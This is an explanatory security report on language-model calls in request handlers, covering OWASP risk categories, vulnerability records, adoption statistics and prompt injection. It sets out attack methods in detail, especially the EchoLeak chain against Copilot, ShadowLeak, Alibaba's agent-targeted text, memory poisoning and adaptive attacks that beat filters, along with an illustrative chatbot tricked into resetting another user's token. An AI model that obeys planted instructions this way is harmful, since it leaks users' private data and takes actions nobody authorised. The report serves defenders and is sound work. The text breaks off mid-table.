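# Language model calls in production software and the security risks they bring

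## What does a language model do inside a request handler?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Most people know these models from chat windows, but ordinary software also calls them without the user seeing it. For example, a website can pass a customer's words to a model while handling the customer's request, then use the output. This interests security researchers because strangers often write part of the input, and the output may end up in a web page, a database query or a payment order.

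### One support page, step by step

When a logged-in customer submits a message on an online shop's support page, the browser sends it to an address on the shop's server. A piece of code there, called the request handler, receives the message, processes it and returns a response.

The handler first uses the session cookie, a value the server issued at login, to identify the customer. It then fetches that customer's recent orders from the database. Fetching records or documents to place in a model's input is called retrieval. Next, the handler assembles the prompt, which is the whole text the model will receive. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to answer questions about this shop's orders, stay polite, and offer a refund if a parcel is more than ten days late. The order records come next, followed by the customer's message. The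 handler sends the prompt to the model in a request known as a model call and waits for the response.

The model can return two kinds of output. One is prose for the customer, such as a sentence with the date the parcel left the warehouse, which the handler puts in the page. The other is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies an action and its details, such as a refund of 39 euros for order 48213. The model cannot move money itself, so the handler's code parses the tool call and instructs the payment system. The handler often then calls the model again with the result of the refund to get a confirmation message for the customer. The request path is everything between the arrival of the customer's message and the final response, including the model calls.

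Different people control the text at different points along it.

| Text in the request path | Who can write or alter it |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity, from the session cookie | The shop's server |
| System prompt | The shop's developers |
| Order numbers, dates and prices | The shop's own code |
| Free text in the order records, such as gift notes and product titles | Customers, gift senders, outside sellers |
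| The support message | Anyone with an account |
| The model's output | Nobody directly, but everyone who wrote part of the prompt can influence it |

Untrusted text is any text that someone other than the application's operator can write or alter. It is easy to miss in the free-text fields of an order record, because most of the record is the shop's own data. If the shop lets outside sellers choose their product titles, a seller's words enter the prompt whenever a buyer of that product asks for help, so the title is as untrusted as the buyer's message.

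### The same page without a model

Before the shop added the model, its support page might have had a drop-down menu of problems, a field for the order number and a message box. The handler would check that the order number consisted of digits and look it up with a parameterized query, which sends the database the command and the value separately. It would then check that the order belonged to the customer. If the customer had chosen "late parcel" and the parcel was more than ten days late, the code would issue a refund. The message would go to an employee.

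A developer could list what each of those inputs is able to do. The message cannot trigger a refund, however the customer words it, because no code path leads from the message to the payment system. Handlers like this also have security flaws, such as a missing ownership check or a database query built by concatenating strings. But a reviewer can find such mistakes by reading the code, because the code determines what the handler does.

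With the model in place, the list becomes very hard to write. The message now affects whether the model outputs a refund call and which order the call is for. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI applications, explains the difference by comparison with older defenses. A database can separate commands from values and a browser can separate markup from text, but a model receives instructions, message and records as one stream, with no enforced boundary between them.

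Developers try to mark a boundary between their instructions and the user's input. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University include a sample system prompt for a customer service assistant. It consists of a role, some numbered rules, a heading announcing that user input starts below, a row of dashes, and then the customer's text. The dashes may help, but the model receives them as part of the same text as everything else. The notes warn against treating a system prompt as a security boundary, and compare it to checks that run in the user's browser, which the user can bypass.

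### Trust boundaries, sinks and attack surface

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from an untrusted source into code that relies on it. *LLMs in Applications*, an article by the security testing firm Include Security, treats a model as a trust boundary in both directions. Untrusted text enters the model and can shape its output, so an application should trust the output no more than that text.

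Whether bad output does damage depends on where it goes. A sink is a point in the program where data can do harm if an attacker controls it. The support page has two obvious sinks, the customer's browser and the payment system. The browser will run a script hidden in the answer if the handler inserts the answer into the page without encoding it.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data in or get data out. To assess what a model adds to it, Include Security recommends asking what the model can access, then assuming that anyone who can talk to the model can access the same things. In its example, which is similar to the shop's page, a support chatbot can search public documents and call an account service that resets a user's security token, a secret such as a key to another service. The account service adds a lot to the attack surface, while the documents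 add little because anyone can already see them.

In the example, the system prompt permits users to reset only their own tokens. A user named Eve asks the chatbot to reset Bob's token, and it refuses. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot resets the token and shows her the new one. Include Security invented this exchange for illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often a real model would accept such a crude claim, and a current model might well refuse. The design is bad either way, because a sentence in the prompt was the only protection for Bob's token.

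Include Security would prefer that the chatbot tell users how to reset a token themselves. If the shop wants the model to start the action, the firm advises letting the model's output supply only the action's name. The application then adds the logged-in user's credential in a part of the request that the output cannot change, and asks the user to confirm outside the chat. Eve can then reset only her own token, which she could already do. The shop's refund handler would similarly take the customer's identity from the session cookie, check that order 48213 belongs to that customer, and enforce the ten-day rule in code.

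Adding the model call increased the shop's attack surface because old inputs, including some stored in the database, can now reach parts of the system they didn't reach before. The shop did not open any new address to the internet, and the page still accepts the same message from the same people.

### Five names for what can go wrong

Many of the terms for these risks come from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on application security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. The first two editions came out in 2023 and 2025, and OWASP (2026) released the third in August. Five of the list's categories closely fit the support page.

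Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes a model depart from what the developer intended. It is direct when the user types the text, as in Eve's second message, and indirect when the text arrives in retrieved content, such as a product title containing instructions.

Sensitive information disclosure is the release of confidential data to someone with no right to it, through a model's output or a related channel such as a log. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* says the data can come from the model's training or from material in the current session. The shop should worry mostly about the session. If the handler retrieves other customers' orders along with the right ones, a user can get them by asking the model. Instructing the model to keep those orders private gives limited protection because, according to OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*,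 the model may not follow the instruction.

Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another part of the system without first checking or encoding it enough. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers output sent to places such as browsers, databases, file paths, email templates and the system shell, where a line of text can run as a command.

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so that a bad output can turn into a damaging action. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists model mistakes as well as prompt injection among the triggers, so the damage does not require an attacker. A refund tool that accepts any order number and any amount would give a model excessive agency even if the handler checked the format of every tool call.

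Unbounded consumption is model use without effective limits, which lets an attacker exhaust a service's capacity or run up its costs. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls running up the costs "denial of wallet". For example, if a shop pays for each model call, an attacker can run up its bill by using a script to send it messages all night.

OWASP's risk names are safer to use than its numbers, which change between editions. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 list and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. The scope has also changed. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the current list covers the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list for agentic applications covers the model as an actor with tools, lasting memory and downstream effects. A support page that can issue refunds is a borderline case.

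### What a vulnerability record contains

People who want to know how common these flaws are can turn to public records, which come in a few forms. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Organizations with authority over a particular set of products assign a CVE identifier to each vulnerability that enters the program's catalogue, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE record can contain little detail. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* lists its contents as the identifier, a brief description, and references to reports and advisories.

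OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number names a type of weakness, while a specific hole in one product gets a CVE identifier once it is public. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which it becomes part of a web page's code.

A security advisory on GitHub notifies users of the affected packages and versions, and includes a severity rating and usually one or more CWE types. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no field for whether a language model plays a part in the attack. The paper gives the example of spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. Its advisory is labelled CWE-94, code injection, which correctly describes the defect in the code but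 doesn't show that the defect was reached through prompt templates and model-generated content.

These advisories also cover only packages that other people install. The shop wrote its own handler and nobody else runs it, so if a developer finds the refund flaw and fixes it the next day, there may never be a public record of it.

### Three kinds of flaw under one label

People say "AI vulnerability" for at least three different things, and the shop could have all of them at once.

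A customer's message might cause the model to output a refund call for somebody else's order, and the handler then pays the refund. The attack wouldn't be possible without the model call, so flaws of this kind can be called LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities.

The shop might also run its own model with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Shifat and colleagues cite an advisory for unsafe deserialization in vLLM, which means that the program rebuilds data structures from untrusted bytes. In the worst case, this lets an attacker run code on the server, regardless of how the model would have answered. This is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability, an ordinary flaw in AI software that could also occur in a program unrelated to AI.

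Or a developer might have asked a coding assistant to write the order lookup, and the assistant might have written code that inserts the order number directly into the database command. The finished page would contain a textbook SQL injection vulnerability. An attacker could exploit it without any model running, because the only model involved was used months earlier, on the developer's machine.

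Only the refund flaw results from calling a model in production, but a search for AI-related advisories returns both it and the vLLM flaw, so statistics based on such searches can include both. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and got 295 results. Of the 133 packages, which they checked by hand, 33 had little or nothing to do with language models and accounted for 35 advisories. Another 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate models. The rest were general infrastructure that often appears alongside them. This classification of packages is useful, but 226 is not a count of flaws that arise from model calls, because a package can exist purely for language models and still have a flaw, like the one in vLLM, in which the model's behavior plays no part.

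Flaws in AI-written code are a confounder, because coding assistants could change the total number of software bugs independently of model calls in the request path. Vulnerability categories also sometimes combine flaws in AI-written code with flaws in how applications handle model output. OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling included a scenario in which a model writes insecure code for a software company, and Respan reports that the 2026 edition extends the category to insecure code from assistants. More incidents in that category could therefore mean that more applications mishandle a model's output, or only that more programmers accept an assistant's code without checking it.

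## How common are model calls in production software?

There is no good public count of the applications that call a language model while serving a user. The nearest substitutes are a count of public code that could make such calls, telemetry from one monitoring company's customers, and surveys of businesses about whether they use AI. All show fast growth, but they measure somewhat different things and barely capture some of the ways a model call gets into a product.

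### Four ways a model call gets into a product

The shop's own developers added the model call to its support page. They would have opened an account with a model provider and installed the provider's software development kit (SDK), a library that handles sending a prompt and reading the answer. Then they would have added a few lines to the request handler. This is called a direct API call. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The shop's staff know about the call because they wrote it and the provider sends a bill.

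Developers can also build on an agent framework, a library that calls the model in a loop until the task ends. It keeps track of the task, carries out tool calls and returns the results to the model. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a report on model use among the monitoring company's customers, lists LangChain, LangGraph, Pydantic AI and Vercel AI SDK as examples. A framework saves work, but the developers write less of the code that handles each request and so know less about it. Datadog warns that frameworks put retries, branching and calls to several tools "one import away" and make it harder for engineers to understand what happens at runtime. Someone reviewing the shop's code might see a list of tools and a single function call, with most of the logic inside the library.

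Sometimes a vendor adds model calls to software that a business already uses. Suppose the shop rents its help-desk software, and the vendor adds a feature that uses a model to summarize each complaint before an employee opens it. The model call runs on the vendor's servers, and the prompt contains messages from the shop's customers. The shop's developers didn't write any of this, and if the vendor turns the feature on for everyone, nobody at the shop decided to use it.

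A plug-in or module is third-party code that an operator installs in its own system. The shop might use a plug-in to display product reviews for years before a new version adds a model-written summary above them. Unlike the help-desk feature, the plug-in runs inside the shop's own site and keeps whatever database access the shop gave the old version.

An operator can easily acquire a vendor feature or a changed plug-in through an update, without a security review. Companies tend to hold security reviews for things that are visibly new, such as a new supplier, and an update to approved software doesn't look new. They also have good reason to install updates quickly, because updates often close known security holes, and many systems install them automatically. The vendor might advertise "smart summaries" in the release notes without mentioning that customer reviews written by strangers now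 go into a prompt. The shop may have been sensible to approve the plug-in when it copied reviews from a database to a page, but nobody assessed then what the same access allows once untrusted text can influence the plug-in's output.

Some operators will notice, because a vendor may leave the feature off until an administrator accepts new terms, or a large customer's contract may require the vendor to disclose it. The adoption figures below can't show how often that happens.

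Even a direct API call can behave differently after its review. Datadog points out that changing the model, prompt or retrieved material can alter an application's costs and failure rate without an obvious code change. Such changes can presumably also alter its resistance to attack.

### Public code on GitHub

According to *Octoverse* (2025), the annual report of the code-hosting company GitHub, more than 1.1 million public repositories used an LLM SDK in August 2025. A repository holds a project's code and its history. Developers had created 693,867 of these repositories in the previous 12 months. The report gives a growth rate of 178% for the total, which implies that about 406,000 public repositories used an SDK a year earlier.

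Almost all of the growth came from new projects. Subtracting the new repositories from GitHub's more exact total of 1.13 million leaves about 436,000 older ones, so only about 30,000 existing projects seem to have added an SDK during the year. That estimate is very rough because it uses rounded figures and ignores deleted projects. Still, it suggests that the count mostly reflects new projects and is little help in judging how many established applications have added a model call.

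GitHub's count of 1.1 million repositories that import an SDK doesn't show how many are used in production, though GitHub describes them as mainstream adoption. Many projects on GitHub never have a user, and a student's exercise or an abandoned demo counts as much as a busy support page. The count is also cumulative, as the chart in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* shows, so a project can stay in it long after its author loses interest. New repositories with an SDK made up only about 1% of all public repositories created that year.

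GitHub offers some evidence that projects were moving into production. Among AI projects, the number of Python repositories grew by 50.7%, while the number using notebooks grew by 17.8%. Developers use notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, mainly for experiments. But GitHub also reports that notebooks were keeping pace with Python again by the end of the year, so this evidence is weak.

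In other ways the count is too low. It covers only public repositories, but 81.5% of contributions on GitHub in 2025 went to private ones, where companies keep most of their commercial code. The shop's support page would almost certainly be missing from the count. The SDKs that GitHub lists as included come from OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and several others, but Anthropic and Google are not on the list. A public plug-in that calls a model adds at most one to the total, even if ten thousand shops install it.

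GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) came out on October 28, and press coverage focused on the use of AI to write code. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026; Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). These figures measure how software is written, and the finished software may contain no model calls. Neither article gives a newer count of repositories with an SDK than the one from August 2025, which is now more than a year old.

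Extending the series also requires checking that the definitions match. The 2025 edition reported nearly 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) for that year, while Rojas gives 12.9 billion for the same year in the 2026 edition. One likely reason for the gap is that GitHub mostly reported public activity in 2025, while the 2026 totals generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes.

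### Services that are already running

Telemetry from live services gives much more direct evidence of how common model calls are. Datadog sells software that records the activity of running applications, including their model calls, and its report uses these records from more than a thousand customers. Just over 9% of organizations used an agent framework in early 2025, and almost 18% did by the beginning of 2026. The number of services using one more than doubled. The pattern was similar for startups, mid-sized companies and large enterprises, so startups alone don't account for the growth.

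Datadog identified frameworks from the libraries that each monitored service depends on. This is better evidence of production use than an import in a public repository, because somebody is running the service and paying to monitor it. A dependency doesn't prove that the framework handles users' requests, since a service can include a library that it rarely or never uses. The share of organizations that make model calls is probably higher than 18%, because developers can call a model directly without a framework.

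The number of customers using OpenAI's models also more than doubled in a year, even as OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63%. The share using Google's Gemini rose by 20 percentage points and the share using Anthropic's Claude by 23, which makes their absence from GitHub's list of SDKs look more serious. But these figures cover only organizations that send Datadog records of their model calls. A company that has used OpenAI for two years and turns on Datadog's monitoring today appears as a new user, so some of the doubling may be growth in sales of the monitoring product.

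Datadog acknowledges that its customers take infrastructure seriously and use cloud services more than companies in general. A small shop with a rented website template is unlikely to be a Datadog customer. If that shop's help-desk vendor adds a language model, the calls appear in the data only if the vendor uses Datadog to monitor them.

### Businesses that report using AI

Official surveys cover ordinary companies much better, but they measure AI use in general rather than model calls in software. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses were using AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports that a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, using the same survey, put the figure at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

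According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the survey asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to polish a job advertisement can answer yes, and so can a bank with a model in its payment system. A shop owner who doesn't know that the help-desk vendor has added a model may answer no.

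Many of the businesses that answered yes probably did so because their staff use chatbots. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a separate survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work as of November 2025. That is more than the 18% of businesses that had adopted AI by the end of the year, though the two surveys count different things.

A simple share of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national retailer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was around 37%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Large firms tend to have more customers, so the unweighted figure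 probably understates how many people deal with a business that uses AI.

European figures are similar overall and give more detail on the type of use. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the figures cover businesses with ten or more employees, and that 11.8% used AI to analyze written language and 8.8% to generate written or spoken language. Those two categories are closer to what a language model does, but they don't separate an employee's use of a chat window from a model call in a product, and some text analysis relies on older techniques.

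### How fast is adoption growing?

Every measure rose during 2025, so the direction isn't in doubt. The pace depends heavily on what is being counted.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories with an LLM SDK (GitHub) | August 2024 to August 2025 | About 2.8 times |
| Organizations using an agent framework (Datadog) | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly double |
| US businesses using AI, old survey question (Allen) | Year to September 2025 | About 1.7 times |
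| EU businesses using AI (The Brussels Times) | 2024 to 2025 | About 1.5 times |

The US figure stops in September because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The old question asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", while the new one asks about any business function, including office work such as bookkeeping. Some of the rise from about 9% of firms in mid-2025 to 18% at the end of the year came from this change, so the two figures don't show that AI use doubled in six months.

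The framework figure is probably the best guide to model calls in production software, and it suggests that use roughly doubled in a year. This estimate is a guess based on an unrepresentative group of companies. The repository count likely overstates growth because demos are easy to create, while the surveys include many companies that have no AI in their products. GitHub's figures on contributors to generative AI projects don't show whether growth was slowing by the summer of 2025, because the company gives August 2025 as 3% below the year before in one place and 111% above it in another.

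The share of organizations that have adopted model calls also doesn't reflect growth within each one. A company that goes from one model call to fifty still counts as a single adopter, though an attacker has many more places to try. The number of services that use a framework is a more useful measure of this growth, and it more than doubled. Datadog's data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models that came out later that year or what developers have built with them.

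### What kind of model calls are companies making?

Requests are getting longer. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer and quadrupled for customers at the 90th percentile. Datadog says teams are putting more conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results into their prompts. All of these can contain untrusted text.

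However, much of a typical prompt is still the developer's own writing. Datadog estimated from character counts that system prompts made up 69% of all input tokens in March 2026. If that share was the same a year earlier, the amount of other text in a typical request has also about doubled. But there is no earlier breakdown, so most of the growth may have come from longer instructions.

Most requests to agentic applications don't lead to long chains of service calls. Among requests that made at least one service call, Datadog found that 59% made exactly one and 18% made three or more. It concludes that most agents are still self-contained programs. Even these agents can do harm, since a single call is enough to issue a refund.

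Many companies run several models at once and are slow to retire old ones. More than 70% of the organizations in Datadog's data use at least three models. In March 2026, 22% still used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about as many used the much newer GPT-5.4. A newer model may resist manipulation better, but that only helps the applications whose developers switch to it.

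## How can outside text take over a model call?

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and uses the whole sequence to predict each token of its answer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not internally distinguish between data and instructions.

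Markers such as a row of dashes change how likely each output is, but they don't create that distinction. The model also can't ignore untrusted text, because the customer's message is supposed to influence the answer. Microsoft (2025) therefore counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend.

### Two attacks on the support page

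In a direct injection, the customer is the attacker. They might add a fake notice from the shop's management to a complaint, approving refunds for other people's orders. If the model then outputs a refund call for one of those orders, only the checks in the handler can stop the payment. The customer sees the answer at once and can reword the message and try again, but the shop knows which account sent it.

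In an indirect injection, the attacker never uses the support page. For example, an outside seller could add instructions for AI systems to the end of a product title. The instructions have no effect until a buyer of that product asks about a delivery. The model may then give the answer the seller wanted, such as a false statement that the shop doesn't accept returns.

The session cookie limits customers to their own orders, but it protects less against the seller than against a dishonest customer. When the seller attacks, the cookie is the buyer's, so any resulting tool call has the buyer's permissions and passes the ownership check. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently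 confusable".

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer and considers injection through its stored data unlikely. That is reasonable for this example, where the data is internal and the chatbot doesn't retrieve product reviews, but it would be wrong for a shop that puts titles written by sellers in the prompt. The paper treats the customer's message as a greater concern, including when an attacker has tricked an honest customer into pasting in hostile text.

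### From a translation trick to real products

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a different phrase, and the model followed it even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He hoped that model providers would offer separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing model architectures.

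Goodside typed his attack into the model's input himself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant instructions where an application would later retrieve them. They tested Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and text on that page affected its answers even when the user couldn't see it. They also described injections that could be hidden in images, persist in memory, or spread between email assistants like a computer worm. Their demonstrations covered most of the routes used in later cases, but they didn't report success rates.

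### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organization's data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending a single email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is tracked as CVE-2025-32711.

In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, the attacker controlled only an email, which could come from any address. Copilot could draw on the victim's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

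The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injection attempts. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email when an employee asked an ordinary question. Retrieval systems often split a long text into chunks and pick those closest to the question, so the researchers wrote a long email with headings on many common topics, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each one. A question about any of these topics could then bring the instructions into the prompt.

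The instructions told Copilot to add the most sensitive information in its context to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, a simple formatting language. A user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot output an image in the same notation instead. Browsers fetch images automatically, and the request for this one would carry the stolen data in its address.

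The remaining safeguard was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the sites a browser may load images from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and the researchers found a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server. The email also told its "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

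*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers had nothing to install. According to the paper, Copilot now strips embedded images and this style of link from outside content. The patches also reportedly let organizations keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, though this makes its answers less complete.

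The CVE record appeared on June 11, 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes the calculations for two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some tampering with data, while the database's score included neither assumption. The record still listed no known exploitation after an update in November 2026.

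Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. That overstates it a little, because the only people known to have extracted data were researchers demonstrating the flaw. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", a combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and the attack would have failed if any one had been missing.

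### Every added source is another route

When a developer connects a new source of text to the prompt, everyone who can write to that source can try an injection, which for email means anyone who knows the address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature for users who had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email, and the agent sent inbox data to the attacker's address. The request came from the service's servers instead of the user's browser, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own machines. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests.

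Tool results can also carry instructions, even when they come from a reputable supplier. At the start of December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was returning text aimed at AI agents in place of normal results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text instructed the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's operating instructions. The company called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer was using an agent on his own computer, but a request handler that calls an outside service takes in that service's text in the same way.

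A text filter can miss instructions in an image. If the shop passes customers' photos of damaged parcels to a model, an attacker can upload a photo that contains written instructions. Greshake and colleagues built an early example of a prompt hidden in an image, and Microsoft warns that audio and video carry the same risk.

A handler normally discards a prompt after sending the response, so hostile text in it affects only one request. But if the application saves some of that text and loads it into later prompts, the attack can recur without further action by the attacker. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends the user's AI assistant a prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count includes all attempts, whether or not they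 changed an assistant's memory.

If the memory belongs to one user, the damage usually stays with that user, but a shared store can spread it to others. Suppose the support page saves a summary of each complaint and retrieves similar ones to help with new questions. Hostile text from one customer could remain in a summary and end up in the prompt for another customer's question weeks later, perhaps after the shop has closed the attacker's account.

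*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives an example from earlier research on a chatbot that answers questions from a database. An attacker adds a record containing a made-up answer that there are no job postings. When another user asks about jobs, the chatbot can repeat that answer. The paper also suggests that an attacker could forge a request from a logged-in user's browser to write directly to an agent's memory. The model would not receive any hostile text until it loaded the memory for a later task.

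### Private data and hidden context

Anything in the prompt can end up in the answer, including the developer's instructions. In 2022, Willison got GPT-3 to output its whole prompt, and users of a recruitment startup's Twitter bot got it to reveal its original instructions. A customer on the support page could learn the ten-day refund rule this way. That would do little harm if the handler checks delivery dates in code. A leak would be much more serious if a developer had put a password in the system prompt or the handler had retrieved another customer's orders.

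A direct attacker can read the stolen text on their own screen. In an indirect attack, the model's response goes to the victim, so the attacker needs a way to get the data out. Besides images and links, Microsoft lists tool calls as a way to do this, such as a call that writes to a public code repository. Even a harmless-looking tool can leak information if an outsider can tell whether the application used it. The attacker could have the model call the tool only if the answer to some question about the private data is yes, which reveals one bit at a time.

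### Training models to rank instructions

Microsoft divides defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Training is a probabilistic defense. Model companies train their models to follow a developer's instructions over a user's, and a user's over text from a web page or tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset for this purpose. A model trained this way should treat a command in a product title as part of the title.

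An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of the Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The model therefore seems to resist some attacks consistently but not others.

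An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for the next version, Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a score from one kind of application applies to another. Attackers can also easily make many attempts through a public support page, so David C recommends logging enough to notice the failed tool calls that often come before a successful attack.

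Developers can also label untrusted text themselves. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique surrounds the text with random markers, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this kind of defense. When they adapted the attacks with an automated search, more than 95% succeeded. They broke 12 published defenses in all, most with success rates above 90%.

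### Filtering the input

A filter examines text before the model receives it and blocks or cleans anything that looks like an injection. Many researchers test filters with AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that includes a bank, a travel service and an office workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks whether the attack worked, for example by looking for a transfer from the user's account.

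AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a filter can do well by recognizing their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses by having another model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. For DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, and PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the rewritten attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

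Filters also remove text that the application needs. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. On the support page, a sensitive filter might block a normal complaint from an angry customer, such as "cancel everything and refund me now".

An attacker can also disguise hostile text as ordinary data, so that it doesn't resemble a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this approach. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 filter detected none of 108 such texts, compared with 35% of 935 injected instructions. The data attacks succeeded about half the time with or without the filter.

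### Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who published six design patterns in 2025, assume that some injections will succeed. Once a model has read untrusted text, the application must therefore make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The six patterns would do this on the support page roughly as follows.

| Pattern | On the support page | What it costs or leaves open |
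|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Customers with unusual requests get no help |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before the handler fetches any records | Hostile text can still alter the details of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each record and returns only a yes or no | A hostile record can still produce a wrong answer about itself |
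| Dual LLM | One model reads records but has no tools, and the model with tools never sees the resulting text | The first model can still produce false text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which the application then runs on the records | Hostile text can still alter the details of a call |
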